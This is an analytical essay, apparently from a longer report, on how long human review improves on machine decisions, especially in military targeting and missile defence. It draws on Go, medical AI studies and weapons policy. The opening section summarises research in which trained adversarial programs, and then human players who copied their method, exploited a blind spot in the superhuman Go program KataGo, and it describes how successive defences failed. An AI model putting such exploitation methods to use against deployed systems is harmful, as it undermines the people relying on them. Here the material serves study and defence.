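The board game Go provides the best evidence on what happens when an opponent looks for a machine's weaknesses. Two players place stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Top programs have been stronger than the best people for years, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, by training a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of it. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be stronger than any human. It still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

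The attacking program was bad at Go. It steered KataGo into a type of position that KataGo misjudged but people handle easily. In *Human games*, a set of match records from the same team, Tony Wang, a novice, beat the attacker comfortably.

People could also copy the attack. Kellin Pelrine, an expert player on the team, studied the attacker's games and then beat a leading KataGo-based program in 14 of 15 online games, without computer help during play. Pelrine also beat it after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would make a top human player almost certain to beat anyone.

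#### What the defences achieved

KataGo's developer added examples of the dangerous positions to its training, and the improved program never lost to the original attacker. But Tseng and colleagues then trained the attacker further, using 8% of the computing spent on the defence, and its win rate rose from zero to 92%. They also found a different flaw. KataGo had trained with a rule against repeating positions but failed to account for it in a situation where it mattered.

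Next, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The final defender could beat all the earlier attackers. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games when the defender searched a moderate amount, but only 4% when it searched eight times as much. The last attacker from the nine rounds did better against deep searches, winning 42% of games even when the defender searched much more than that.

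Tseng and colleagues also tried a program with another kind of neural network, in case the design of KataGo's network had caused the flaw. A retrained attacker beat that program in 78% of games.

More recently, Ju, Wu and colleagues combined the two kinds of network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. On 24 games supplied by Wang's team, the combination cut the attack's success rate from about 70% to 24%. But these were existing games, and the earlier defences had also worked against known attacks before failing when researchers trained new attackers against them.

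#### People or better machines

The best argument for a human partner is that the attack also worked on several Go programs that other groups had built. A second program might not have detected the danger, but a human player who knew the pattern would have.

An ordinary test would miss this benefit. Suppose a person who supervises KataGo loses 1% of normal games by wrongly overruling it, but saves 80% of the games it would otherwise lose to the blind spot. The supervisor improves the overall record if opponents exploit the blind spot in more than about 1.2% of games. That share is close to zero against typical opponents, so the supervisor loses more games than they save, but it could be close to 100% against an enemy who has found the flaw.

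These numbers are only an illustration, because people played against KataGo rather than alongside it. But they show why a military three-way comparison should include opponents who search for the machine's weaknesses.

There is also a good argument that the answer is better machines. A program found the attack that Pelrine used, and Pelrine learned it from that program's games. A supervisor who had never seen those games might not have known what to look for. The defences didn't stop attacks, but they did increase the computation needed to carry them out. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much larger collection of attacks, or using methods like the one that worked for Stratego.

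They also suggest updating the program while an attacker is still learning. This could suit an armed force, because the Go attackers depended on a fixed copy of KataGo that they could play as often as they liked. An enemy would first have to steal a copy of the military software or build a close imitation.

The Go results therefore show that the main machine needs a partner that fails in different ways. People can be that partner as long as machines share blind spots that people lack, but nothing in the results suggests that the partner has to be a person.

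A Go match in July 2026 showed how hard it is to judge the gap between people and machines, even in a game with an exact score. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start, although some analysts had thought a person might need six. Shin had studied KataGo for months and noticed that it didn't take desperate risks when behind. The result suggests that long study of a particular machine helps, as it did for the chess amateurs of 2005. But the head start was large, and IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026) quotes Shin as saying that beating AI in an even game is currently impossible.

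### Missile defence

Knowing a machine's blind spot is useful only if the person has time to act on that knowledge. Suppose a missile flies at 900 metres per second and a ship's radar first detects it 27 km away. If the ship has to fire before the missile comes within 9 km, the crew has 20 seconds to make sure the target is not a friendly aircraft and approve the shot. One operator might manage that for a single missile, but if sixty arrive together, as in Work's example, the operator has a third of a second for each.

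Phillips-Levine and colleagues accept that their hopeful argument doesn't cover cases where events outrun human reactions, as they can in missile defence, and force the operator to trust the system completely. An enemy has no reason to slow the pace, and can make the problem worse by firing faster missiles or more of them. In freestyle chess, by contrast, the organisers lengthened the games to relieve the pressure on centaurs. According to Scharre, developers of StarCraft programs also slow them down, because at full speed the AI's units can dodge enemy fire and are almost invincible in small fights.

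Rules can still require human approval long after it has stopped being a real check. Sparrow and Henschke suspect this has happened with C-RAM and with Phalanx, another automated gun system, because the operators are unlikely to contradict the machine. If they are right, the operators make almost no corrections, while waiting for their approval leaves less time to stop the incoming weapon. However, Sparrow and Henschke don't confirm this with a count of how often operators have refused a shot.

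A machine can still be unreliable when people have no time to check it. CNAS (2026), the think tank where Scharre works, cites the US Army's Patriot missile defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. People were in the loop both times and had the authority to prevent the mistakes, but did not use it. Automation was part of the reason they did not understand how the system worked.

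The Patriot cases also count against some of the advice from Phillips-Levine and colleagues, who think operators of fast, proven systems need less familiarity with how those systems behave. That may be true during the few seconds of an engagement, but whoever decides beforehand when to allow automatic fire and how to protect returning friendly aircraft needs to know how the system goes wrong.

Speed is the difference between chess and war that most clearly shortens how long people stay useful. Its effect could spread beyond missile defence. Scharre told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that war as a whole might become too fast for people to manage, perhaps over several decades. For now, an air defence crew may still have hours between raids to check what the system fired at, find out whether decoys fooled it, and change the settings before the next attack.

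## How long the advantage may last

The differences between war and chess affect how soon people stop improving on a machine's results, but they aren't enough to predict a date. A useful question is how accurate a machine has to be before a person who checks its work does more harm than good.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a machine gets a share *e* of cases wrong. A person reviews every answer, corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones and overturns a share *s* of the right ones. (In the correction identity, *c* was a share of all cases, but here it is a share of the machine's errors.) Corrections then make up *e* × *c* of all cases, and wrong overrides make up (1 − *e*) × *s*. The team beats the machine only if

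*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *s*.

As the machine improves, the reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. For a reviewer who catches half of the machine's errors, the limits are:

| Machine's error rate (*e*) | Share of right answers the reviewer can overturn before the team loses its advantage (*s*) |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% |
| 2% | about 1% |
| 0.2% | about 0.1% |

In the last row, an officer who checks 20 answers every working day would cancel out the benefit by overturning one correct answer every ten weeks.

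The rule can also be written as *e* > *s* / (*c* + *s*), which gives the machine error rate below which a particular reviewer should stop reviewing. In the counts that Campagner and colleagues published, radiologists judging knee scans corrected 66% of the machine's errors and overturned 20% of its right answers. Colorectal endoscopists corrected 42% of their machine's errors and overturned 5.5% of its right answers. At those rates, the radiologists could have improved only on a machine that was wrong more than 23% of the time, and theirs was wrong 20% of the time. The endoscopists' threshold was about 12%, and their machine was wrong 27% of the time.

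If the endoscopists' habits stayed the same while the machine's error rate halved every year, their advantage would last about 15 months. To keep it longer, they would have to improve too, for example by overturning the machine's right answers about half as often each year.

One software update can sometimes change whether human review improves on the machine alone. In the Air Force's DASH 2 experiment, a change to one company's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%. Suppose an officer accepts or rejects each recommendation and catches half of the bad ones. Before the change, the officer could reject up to 21% of the good ones without making the results worse than accepting every recommendation. After it, the limit would be under 6%.

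### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that a person reviews everything, but a machine could refer only doubtful cases. Suppose it is wrong 2% of the time and refers the 5% of cases in which its confidence is lowest, which contain half of its errors. It is then wrong in 20% of the referred cases, and the reviewer can overturn up to 12.5% of the right answers among them, instead of 1%, before review lowers accuracy. But the reviewer can no longer correct the other half of the errors, and cases that are hard for the machine may be just as hard for the reviewer. In the test of low-confidence questions described earlier, adding people barely raised accuracy.

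Some errors also do more harm than others. If missing a machine error does 100 times as much harm as a wrong override, a reviewer who overturns 10% of the machine's right answers can still reduce total harm, even when the machine's error rate is only 0.2%. If wrong overrides do more harm than missed errors, the limit on wrong overrides becomes stricter.

When people and machines do different parts of a job, there may be no shared decision on which one can overrule the other or be scored against it. For example, a pilot might choose which radar to attack while a drone does the flying. The pilot's contribution lasts until software chooses targets well enough to produce better missions overall, and the drone's flying skill is little indication of when that will happen.

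A machine's error rate depends on the tasks it is given. A new enemy decoy could suddenly raise it from, say, 2% to 20%. Armed forces may also give software harder tasks as it improves, which would keep the error rate up.

### Why people may catch fewer errors

The table assumes that people keep catching half of the machine's errors, which may be optimistic. Developers can most easily fix the mistakes that users notice and report, so the remaining mistakes are increasingly the ones people miss.

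People may also check less carefully once they trust a machine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%.

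In another experiment in the review, ten British breast-screening readers examined the same 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI missed was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The readers seem to have missed cancers they could have found alone because the AI had not flagged them.

The machines in both experiments made far more errors than a system in normal use would, so the experiments don't show how large the effect is in practice. People might do better with a real system because they have more experience with it, or worse because they rarely see it fail.

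#### The endoscopist study

People can also lose skill when machines do part of their work. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this at four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021 to spot growths in the bowel. The clinics then switched the AI on or off according to the date of the examination, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

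The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years' experience on average. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days when it was off, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. This was a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

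The study did not randomly assign endoscopists to AI exposure, so something else may have changed at the same time. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced. The endoscopists may have been more tired or rushed. Osmani also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, and suggested they might have changed their habits instead.

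The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change measurably. These are the more dangerous growths, so the fall in the overall detection rate may overstate the harm to patients. However, the study was too small to rule out a drop in how many were found.

#### After the AI is gone

A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced endoscopists found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before the AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% after it was removed. None of these changes was statistically significant.

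The seven inexperienced endoscopists' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and was 36.3% afterwards. The difference between the first and last phases almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which endoscopist had performed each examination. The endoscopists showed no measurable lasting gain or loss of skill. Some performed very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

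The studies are compatible, because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. A temporary loss would matter less to a force with time to retrain than to a crew whose software fails halfway through a mission. Like the Polish endoscopists, that crew would have to work without AI while still used to having it.

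Neither study measured *c* directly, because the endoscopists worked without AI and had no machine errors to correct. If *c* fell from 50% to about 40%, the same proportional drop as in the Polish detection rate, the limit on wrong overrides for a machine with a 2% error rate would fall from 1.0% to 0.8%. A tenfold improvement in the machine would lower the limit much more. Skill loss does the most damage when the machine is unavailable.

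### Training and design

The mammogram experiment gives some indirect evidence that training could help. When the AI was wrong, very experienced readers rated more than twice as many cases correctly as inexperienced ones. With a machine that errs 2% of the time, that difference would raise the limit on wrong overrides from 0.4% to 0.9%. But long experience is not the same as a training course, and even very experienced readers did badly when the AI was wrong.

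General training on AI may not be enough to protect people from bad advice. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI. Those who received advice containing deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the harm without preventing it.

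People who learn a task with AI may also gain skills they can use later. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six endoscopists trained either with AI or conventionally. Those trained with AI did better on quality measures when they later worked independently. With only six people, differences in talent could easily explain this, and the larger Norwegian trial found no similar benefit.

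Designers can try to make errors easier to spot. Campagner and colleagues recommend that a system show where it is uncertain and offer alternative answers. They did not test this recommendation, and Vaccaro and colleagues' review of experiments found no significant average benefit from confidence displays.

Sánchez suggests that the effort needed to check the AI's work matters. In a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. A radiologist can quickly inspect a spot the AI has marked. When 50 physicians worked through written cases, those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A physician may have to repeat most of the reasoning to check a complete diagnosis.

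The two trials differ in too many ways to prove this explanation, and the Swedish one didn't measure the AI's performance on its own. But the explanation suggests a useful experiment for planning software. One group of officers would receive a finished plan, and another would receive the same plan broken into claims they could check quickly, such as each aircraft's fuel and the cloud over each target. Planting the same errors in both versions would show whether the second format raises *c*.

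### Amodei's brief centaur phase

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, applied the chess precedent to programming in a February 2026 New York Times podcast, transcribed in StationLM's *Anthropic's Chief on A.I* (2026). He said software was already in its "centaur phase". He thought demand for engineers might even rise during it, but "the period may be very brief". He expected AI to do part of an engineer's work at first and later all of it, while engineers moved up to managing the systems.

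Amodei estimated that human-machine teams kept their advantage in chess for 15 to 20 years. The tournament record supports an estimate of 7 to 12 years, which if anything strengthens his case that the advantage may be brief. He also worried about speed because he expected changes that once took decades to take only a few years.

The main objection to extending Amodei's forecast to war is that software gives a machine unusually good feedback. A program either passes its tests or fails them, and developers can run the tests as often as they like. In *Dario Amodei*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel from the same month, Amodei was very confident about tasks whose results can be verified, and a little less so about tasks such as planning a mission to Mars. Planning a battle is more like planning the Mars mission, because nobody can fight the battle repeatedly to test the plan.

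Amodei replied that models already apply much of what they learn on verifiable tasks to other tasks. DASH 3 is at least consistent with this, since the best software produced workable plans for problems that were new to it. But the judges scored whether those plans looked viable, and nobody tested them in a real operation.

Organisations also adopt software more slowly than it improves. Amodei gave Patel the example of large companies, which have to get new tools past their lawyers and security staff. Armed forces face similar obstacles, so human-machine teams could remain in service for years after they stop outperforming machines alone. Their continued use would then be poor evidence that people still improve the results.

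### Kulveit's many transitions

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, doubts that there will be a single transition. *Cyborg Periods*, a 2023 post based mostly on Kulveit's ideas, divides the history of each field into stages. In the human period, people are much more capable than AI. In the cyborg period, teams are much more capable than people or AI alone. In the AI period, AI is much more capable than people, and adding people makes little difference.

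Fields can pass through these stages at different times. According to the post, some may never reach the AI period, and others may have a very short cyborg period or skip it. War, like the economy, includes many fields, so by this account there is no single answer to how long human-machine teams will keep their advantage in it. A force could reach the AI period in missile defence while its generals' work was still in the human period.

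This staged account fits the evidence better than a single date for all military tasks, but it doesn't predict how long each stage will last. The post acknowledges that the result also depends on how finely one divides the work. "Battle management" could be treated as one field with a long cyborg period, or as 13 decisions, several of which software already makes better alone.

Automating simpler tasks could also reduce what people contribute to difficult ones, even if the software for the difficult tasks has not improved. If software takes over the simpler decisions, junior officers may not get the practice they need for the harder ones. Amodei raised the same problem about law firms, where AI could take over the junior work that prepares lawyers to become senior partners.

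A comment under the post discusses why adding a person could make a strong system worse, even though the system could in principle ignore bad advice. If the person's advice is worse than the AI's in 99.9% of cases, the system has to recognise the other 0.1%, which it may not be able to do. The break-even rule expresses the same point numerically. The comment also suggests asking how someone with a fixed budget, say $1,000 for a project, should divide it between people and AI. If the best share for people falls towards zero, the cyborg period is ending.

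### Moving up to supervision

A more hopeful view is that people will keep moving to higher-level work. By May 2026 Dario Amodei was giving this possibility more weight. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reports Amodei's argument that if AI automates 90% of a job, the 10% left to people expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive.

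Amdahl's law, a rule in computing, says that the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole can become. If ten hours of planning include one hour that only a person can do, software that finishes the other nine instantly makes the whole job ten times faster, and only the person's hour remains. The person is valuable as long as software can't do that hour's work, but the force also has a strong reason to automate it.

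Moving people up to higher-level decisions may therefore extend their advantage only temporarily. An officer who no longer checks individual routes might check which targets the software has chosen. The break-even rule then applies to the choice of targets, and the officer's advantage lasts until the software makes few enough mistakes there too. To keep an advantage indefinitely, people would need an endless supply of higher levels and would have to remain useful for long enough at each one.

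Supervision can also be less useful than direct work. In the stock-ordering game, people who only gave the model general guidance did not improve its results.

Ross Douthat, who interviewed Amodei for the New York Times, raised radiology as a counterexample to Amodei's fears. He said hospitals had kept hiring radiologists even though AI had been better than them at reading some scans for a while. Amodei thought patients might want a person involved for the sake of human contact. Hospitals may also need radiologists for work other than reading scans. Neither explanation requires radiologists to improve the AI's readings, so employment figures can't show whether the team outperforms AI alone.

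### Software and mathematics in 2026

Programming is the best current test of these forecasts because AI already does much of the work. Amodei told Patel that AI was writing 90% of the code at Anthropic and at some of its customers. Small (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Says AI Could Replace Software Engineers* that in January 2026 Amodei described engineers at his company who no longer wrote code but edited what the model wrote. He also predicted that models might do "most, maybe all" of what software engineers did within six to twelve months, a period that ends in January 2027. Munis (2026) reported in *It's going to be painful for a lot of people* that the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, went further and suggested that software engineers could go extinct that year.

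These statements are compatible with a ten-fold rise in engineers' productivity because Amodei separates several milestones. AI could write all the code before it can do all the surrounding work, such as setting up computers and testing features. It could then do everything engineers do today, while the engineers move on to managing it. He also expects demand for engineers to fall by 90%, but only after that.

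Patel objected that the share of code AI writes is a poor measure of progress, because compilers (programs that translate a programmer's instructions into machine code) already write all the code that computers run. He also hadn't seen the flood of new software that a huge rise in productivity should produce. Amodei agreed that lines of code were a weak measure and said the gains would take time to spread.

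The share of code written by AI is even less informative about the team's advantage. If AI writes 90% of a program and an engineer edits it, the engineer may be preventing serious failures, changing little or introducing new mistakes. Judges could score the programs blind before and after the edits, as suggested earlier for battle plans, but Amodei's and Patel's figures include no such comparison. The figures support the view that engineers' jobs are changing quickly, but they don't show whether engineers still improve the results.

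Human checkers should find it even harder to stay useful in mathematics. If an AI system writes a proof in a formal language, a program can check every step. Almost no errors remain in the steps that pass, so by the break-even rule a person who rejects one will almost always be wrong. People can still check that the formal statement expresses the problem they meant, choose which problems matter and explain the result to others.

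Kulveit's division by task therefore describes mathematics better than a single date would. People can lose their role in checking proofs and still help choose questions. Supporters of supervision could say that choosing questions is the higher level to which people move. But people's involvement would no longer be evidence that a team finds better proofs than the machine alone, because they would be doing a different task.

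No program can verify a whole military plan the way a proof checker verifies a mathematical proof. Software can confirm that an aircraft has enough fuel to reach its target, but not that the enemy will behave as the plan assumes. Officers' checks will probably stop being useful first on the parts of a plan that software can verify.

### Signs that an advantage is ending

An armed force doesn't have to wait for a forecast to come true. It can measure whether its people still improve the machine's results each time the software changes:

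| Measurement | Sign that the advantage is ending | What is known for military tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Team's score minus the machine's score | It shrinks towards zero with each new version | The published DASH results include no such comparison |
| Share of overrides that prove right | It falls towards half, if both kinds of mistake cost the same | No published counts from the DASH trials or for C-RAM |
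| Share of machine errors that people catch | It falls as people come to trust the machine | No published rate for DASH |
| People's score without the machine | It falls after months of using the software | One result from DASH 3 (48% of plans viable), with no later comparison |
| Best share of the budget to spend on people | It falls towards zero | Not known for the teams in these trials |

Sánchez proposes similar measures for hospitals, including how often doctors override an AI and how well they perform without it, but says researchers still need to test whether these work as safety indicators. A low override rate is ambiguous by itself, because operators may be overriding less either because the machine is better or because they have stopped paying attention.

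Evaluators can separate these explanations by planting machine errors in exercises. Estimating *c* to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 errors, and a machine that is wrong 0.2% of the time would need about 50,000 cases to make that many. Planting errors would be much faster, but they have to be as hard to spot as real ones, and operators who expect them may be unusually alert.

The Air Force has published that the best DASH 3 battle-planning software produced unworkable plans about 3% of the time. If officers had to accept or replace each plan and caught half of the unworkable ones, the team would do worse than the software alone if they also replaced more than about 1.5% of the workable plans with unworkable ones. Nobody has published how often officers make either kind of change. The result would apply only to the version of the software tested, so the Air Force would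 have to repeat the measurement after each major update.

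## Keeping people in the team for reasons other than results

The case for human involvement often combines two claims, that a person improves the result and that a person should decide whatever the effect on the result. Test scores can settle only the first. If the Air Force found that officers' changes made the software's plans slightly worse, it might still keep the officers for the second reason.

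Whether a person improves a team's results is a separate question from whether a person should be in the team for other reasons. For example, a program that selects enemy vehicles for attack might pick a civilian vehicle by mistake in 20 of every 1,000 cases. When an officer reviews its choices, the number might rise to 25, because the officer sometimes replaces a correct choice with a wrong one. The officer makes the results worse, but someone could still believe that only a person should decide to kill. A mechanic who corrects a program's schedule for servicing trucks might improve the result, but hardly anyone would object if a better program made those corrections unnecessary.

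### The grounds for human decision, and the replies

#### Responsibility under the law of war

The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports the International Committee of the Red Cross's warning that these rules are hard to follow with a weapon whose effects people cannot predict or limit. It also reports that the UN human rights office doubts that machines can make the complex assessments the law requires, and asks who would be accountable for mistakes.

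One reply is that the law already applies to autonomous weapons, and a commander who activates one can be held responsible for that decision. If the machine alone would hit fewer civilians than a team, the duty to take precautions may favour using it. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) urges critics to identify actual problems instead of "phantom concerns", and points out that the usual definition of an autonomous weapon includes mundane systems that have existed for decades. This reply works best for predictable weapons, because it would be hard to blame a commander for an error nobody could have foreseen.

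#### Democratic control

Voters can hold a government responsible for its use of force only if officials and officers direct that force. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) attributes public trust in the armed forces to an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" that starts with the democratic process. Soldiers can also refuse an unlawful order, and a government that uses machines in their place needs fewer people to cooperate.

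But the chain of command can run through the people who choose a mission and set its limits. An operator who approves one shot among hundreds adds little democratic control. The same memorandum orders faster adoption of AI, so its drafters evidently thought this was compatible with the chain of command.

#### The moral weight of killing

Many people believe that a decision to kill should belong to someone who understands what death means and could choose mercy. This objection applies most directly to autonomous weapons that target people, which the Red Cross wants states to ban.

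The reply is that the people who die because of a team's extra mistakes matter too. In the vehicle example, human review leads to attacks on five more civilian vehicles per 1,000 choices, and knowing that a person made the decision would be little comfort to the passengers. An operator who approves strikes all day from a screen may also not think hard about each death.

#### Unintended escalation

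Machines on opposing sides could respond to each other faster than their governments can follow. Pausing to consult a person gives both sides time to discover that an apparent attack was an error.

People also start fights by mistake. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. The case for a pause is therefore strongest when waiting does little harm and the person can use the time to check, and neither is true for a crew with seconds to stop a missile.

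### What the rules require

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack. It also does not ban any type of weapon, as Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told reporters at its release, according to Breaking Defense.

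The directive leaves open what "appropriate" means. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping this ambiguity from the 2012 version. Allies use similarly loose wording. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

The directive's most concrete demand is extra review. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. Two important groups of weapons are exempt:

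- Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that an operator has selected. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) gives "fire and forget" missiles as an example. By this definition, the Ukrainian drones that steer themselves into a target chosen by the operator would probably qualify.
- Some supervised autonomous weapons defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. They may select and fire at objects such as incoming missiles without further input, but an operator must be able to override them.

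The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so it seems not to cover planning software like the Air Force's, even though the software's ranking may largely determine what an officer chooses. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that selects targets should itself count as a weapon system.

This wording may already be out of date. The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version.

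Other American documents differ on how much human control autonomous weapons should have. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence law that a Senate committee approved in June. The law would require ways for operators to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and records of how the weapons selected their targets. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the military's April 2026 targeting doctrine envisages systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of war may require completely autonomous ones. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, which is a stronger promise than any in the 2023 directive.

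The Pentagon does not always follow its own guidelines, either. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that Congress's watchdog surveyed ten officials, each involved in a different military AI project. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use.

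No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, after more than a decade of discussion, a UN conference in Geneva gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). In October, 163 states had supported a call to negotiate such an instrument. The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, and some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". The process could lead to a treaty, but so far it has created no new duty to keep people in control.

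### Whether a person who rarely objects is using judgement

If the rules require human judgement, somebody has to decide whether an operator who approves almost everything is exercising it. A low rate of objections is hard to interpret without knowing how many mistakes the machine made. An officer who correctly rejects two of 1,000 targets has caught half of the machine's mistakes if it made four, but only 2% if it made 100.

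Workload is one reason for doubt. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps using targeting software, the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. For the same amount of work, each person would have had about one-hundredth of the time to spend on each target.

#### Horowitz and Kahn's experiment

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how readily people change a military judgement when given advice. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each, and some features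 were partly or completely hidden.

After giving an answer, participants usually received a recommendation from what they believed was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could then change their answer. In some rounds they received no advice and their first answer stood. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training, and whether the advice was right.

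Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. There were only two possible answers, so if right and wrong advice were equally common, the adviser would have disagreed with participants about half the time. They therefore probably switched to the adviser's answer in nearly half of the disagreements.

With AI advice, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer, compared with 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge can make people overconfident in AI, while more knowledge makes them aware of its limits.

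However, changing an answer can be reasonable rather than a sign of over-reliance. On average, participants got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser. They also had no way of knowing how often it was wrong. The experiment shows how easily people without much skill defer to an adviser, but a trained crew that knew how often its machine was wrong might behave differently.

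Kahn and colleagues partly addressed this in 2025 by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 of the original participants, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong recommendation in 3.9% of cases, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. The cadets were better at the task, but they were still less likely to follow wrong advice after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. Their military training may have helped, though the study can't separate its effect from other differences between the groups.

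Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of cases, but this figure may overstate distrust. The number of cases is about what one would expect if they had counted every easier round with AI advice, including rounds where the advice matched the participant's first answer. In many of these "rejections", the participant may therefore have already been right and had no reason to change.

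#### The Patriot incidents

US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the system that should have distinguished friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. Established practice favoured the automated settings, which made people less likely to catch the automated decision aid's error.

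Both crews were already in the loop, so a rule requiring only that humans be in the loop would have changed nothing. Their presence did not make responsibility clear either, because an investigator would have had to divide the blame among the operators, the people who set their procedures and the designers of the system.

Patriot crews accepted a machine's error, whereas the Vincennes crew rejected a correct identification. To exercise judgement, an operator needs enough time, some information that does not come from the machine, and the skill to recognise when the machine is wrong. Planting errors in exercises, as suggested earlier for measuring a team's advantage, would also test for this judgement. An operator who approves planted errors as readily as correct answers is not exercising it, even with full authority to refuse.

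### When the machine alone scores higher

When a machine outscores people, supporters of human decision-making can reasonably reply that the score may leave out the hardest part of the decision. A test can measure how often a program mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one, but it cannot score a judgment that destroying a bridge is worth the likely deaths of ten civilians, because there is no agreed answer. Supporters can also accept some loss of accuracy on principle, much as courts let some guilty people go free to protect the right to a fair trial. But they should then say how large a loss they would accept. Some may tolerate five additional attacks on civilian vehicles per 1,000, but very few are likely to tolerate fifty.

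Those who would let the machine decide can answer that every avoidable mistake harms someone, and that soldiers can also die because the team that should protect them is too slow. They would keep people responsible for testing the weapon, setting its limits and choosing when to activate it. This argument is convincing only if harm to civilians is included in the machine's score, and if the machine still scores higher against an enemy who is trying to fool it.

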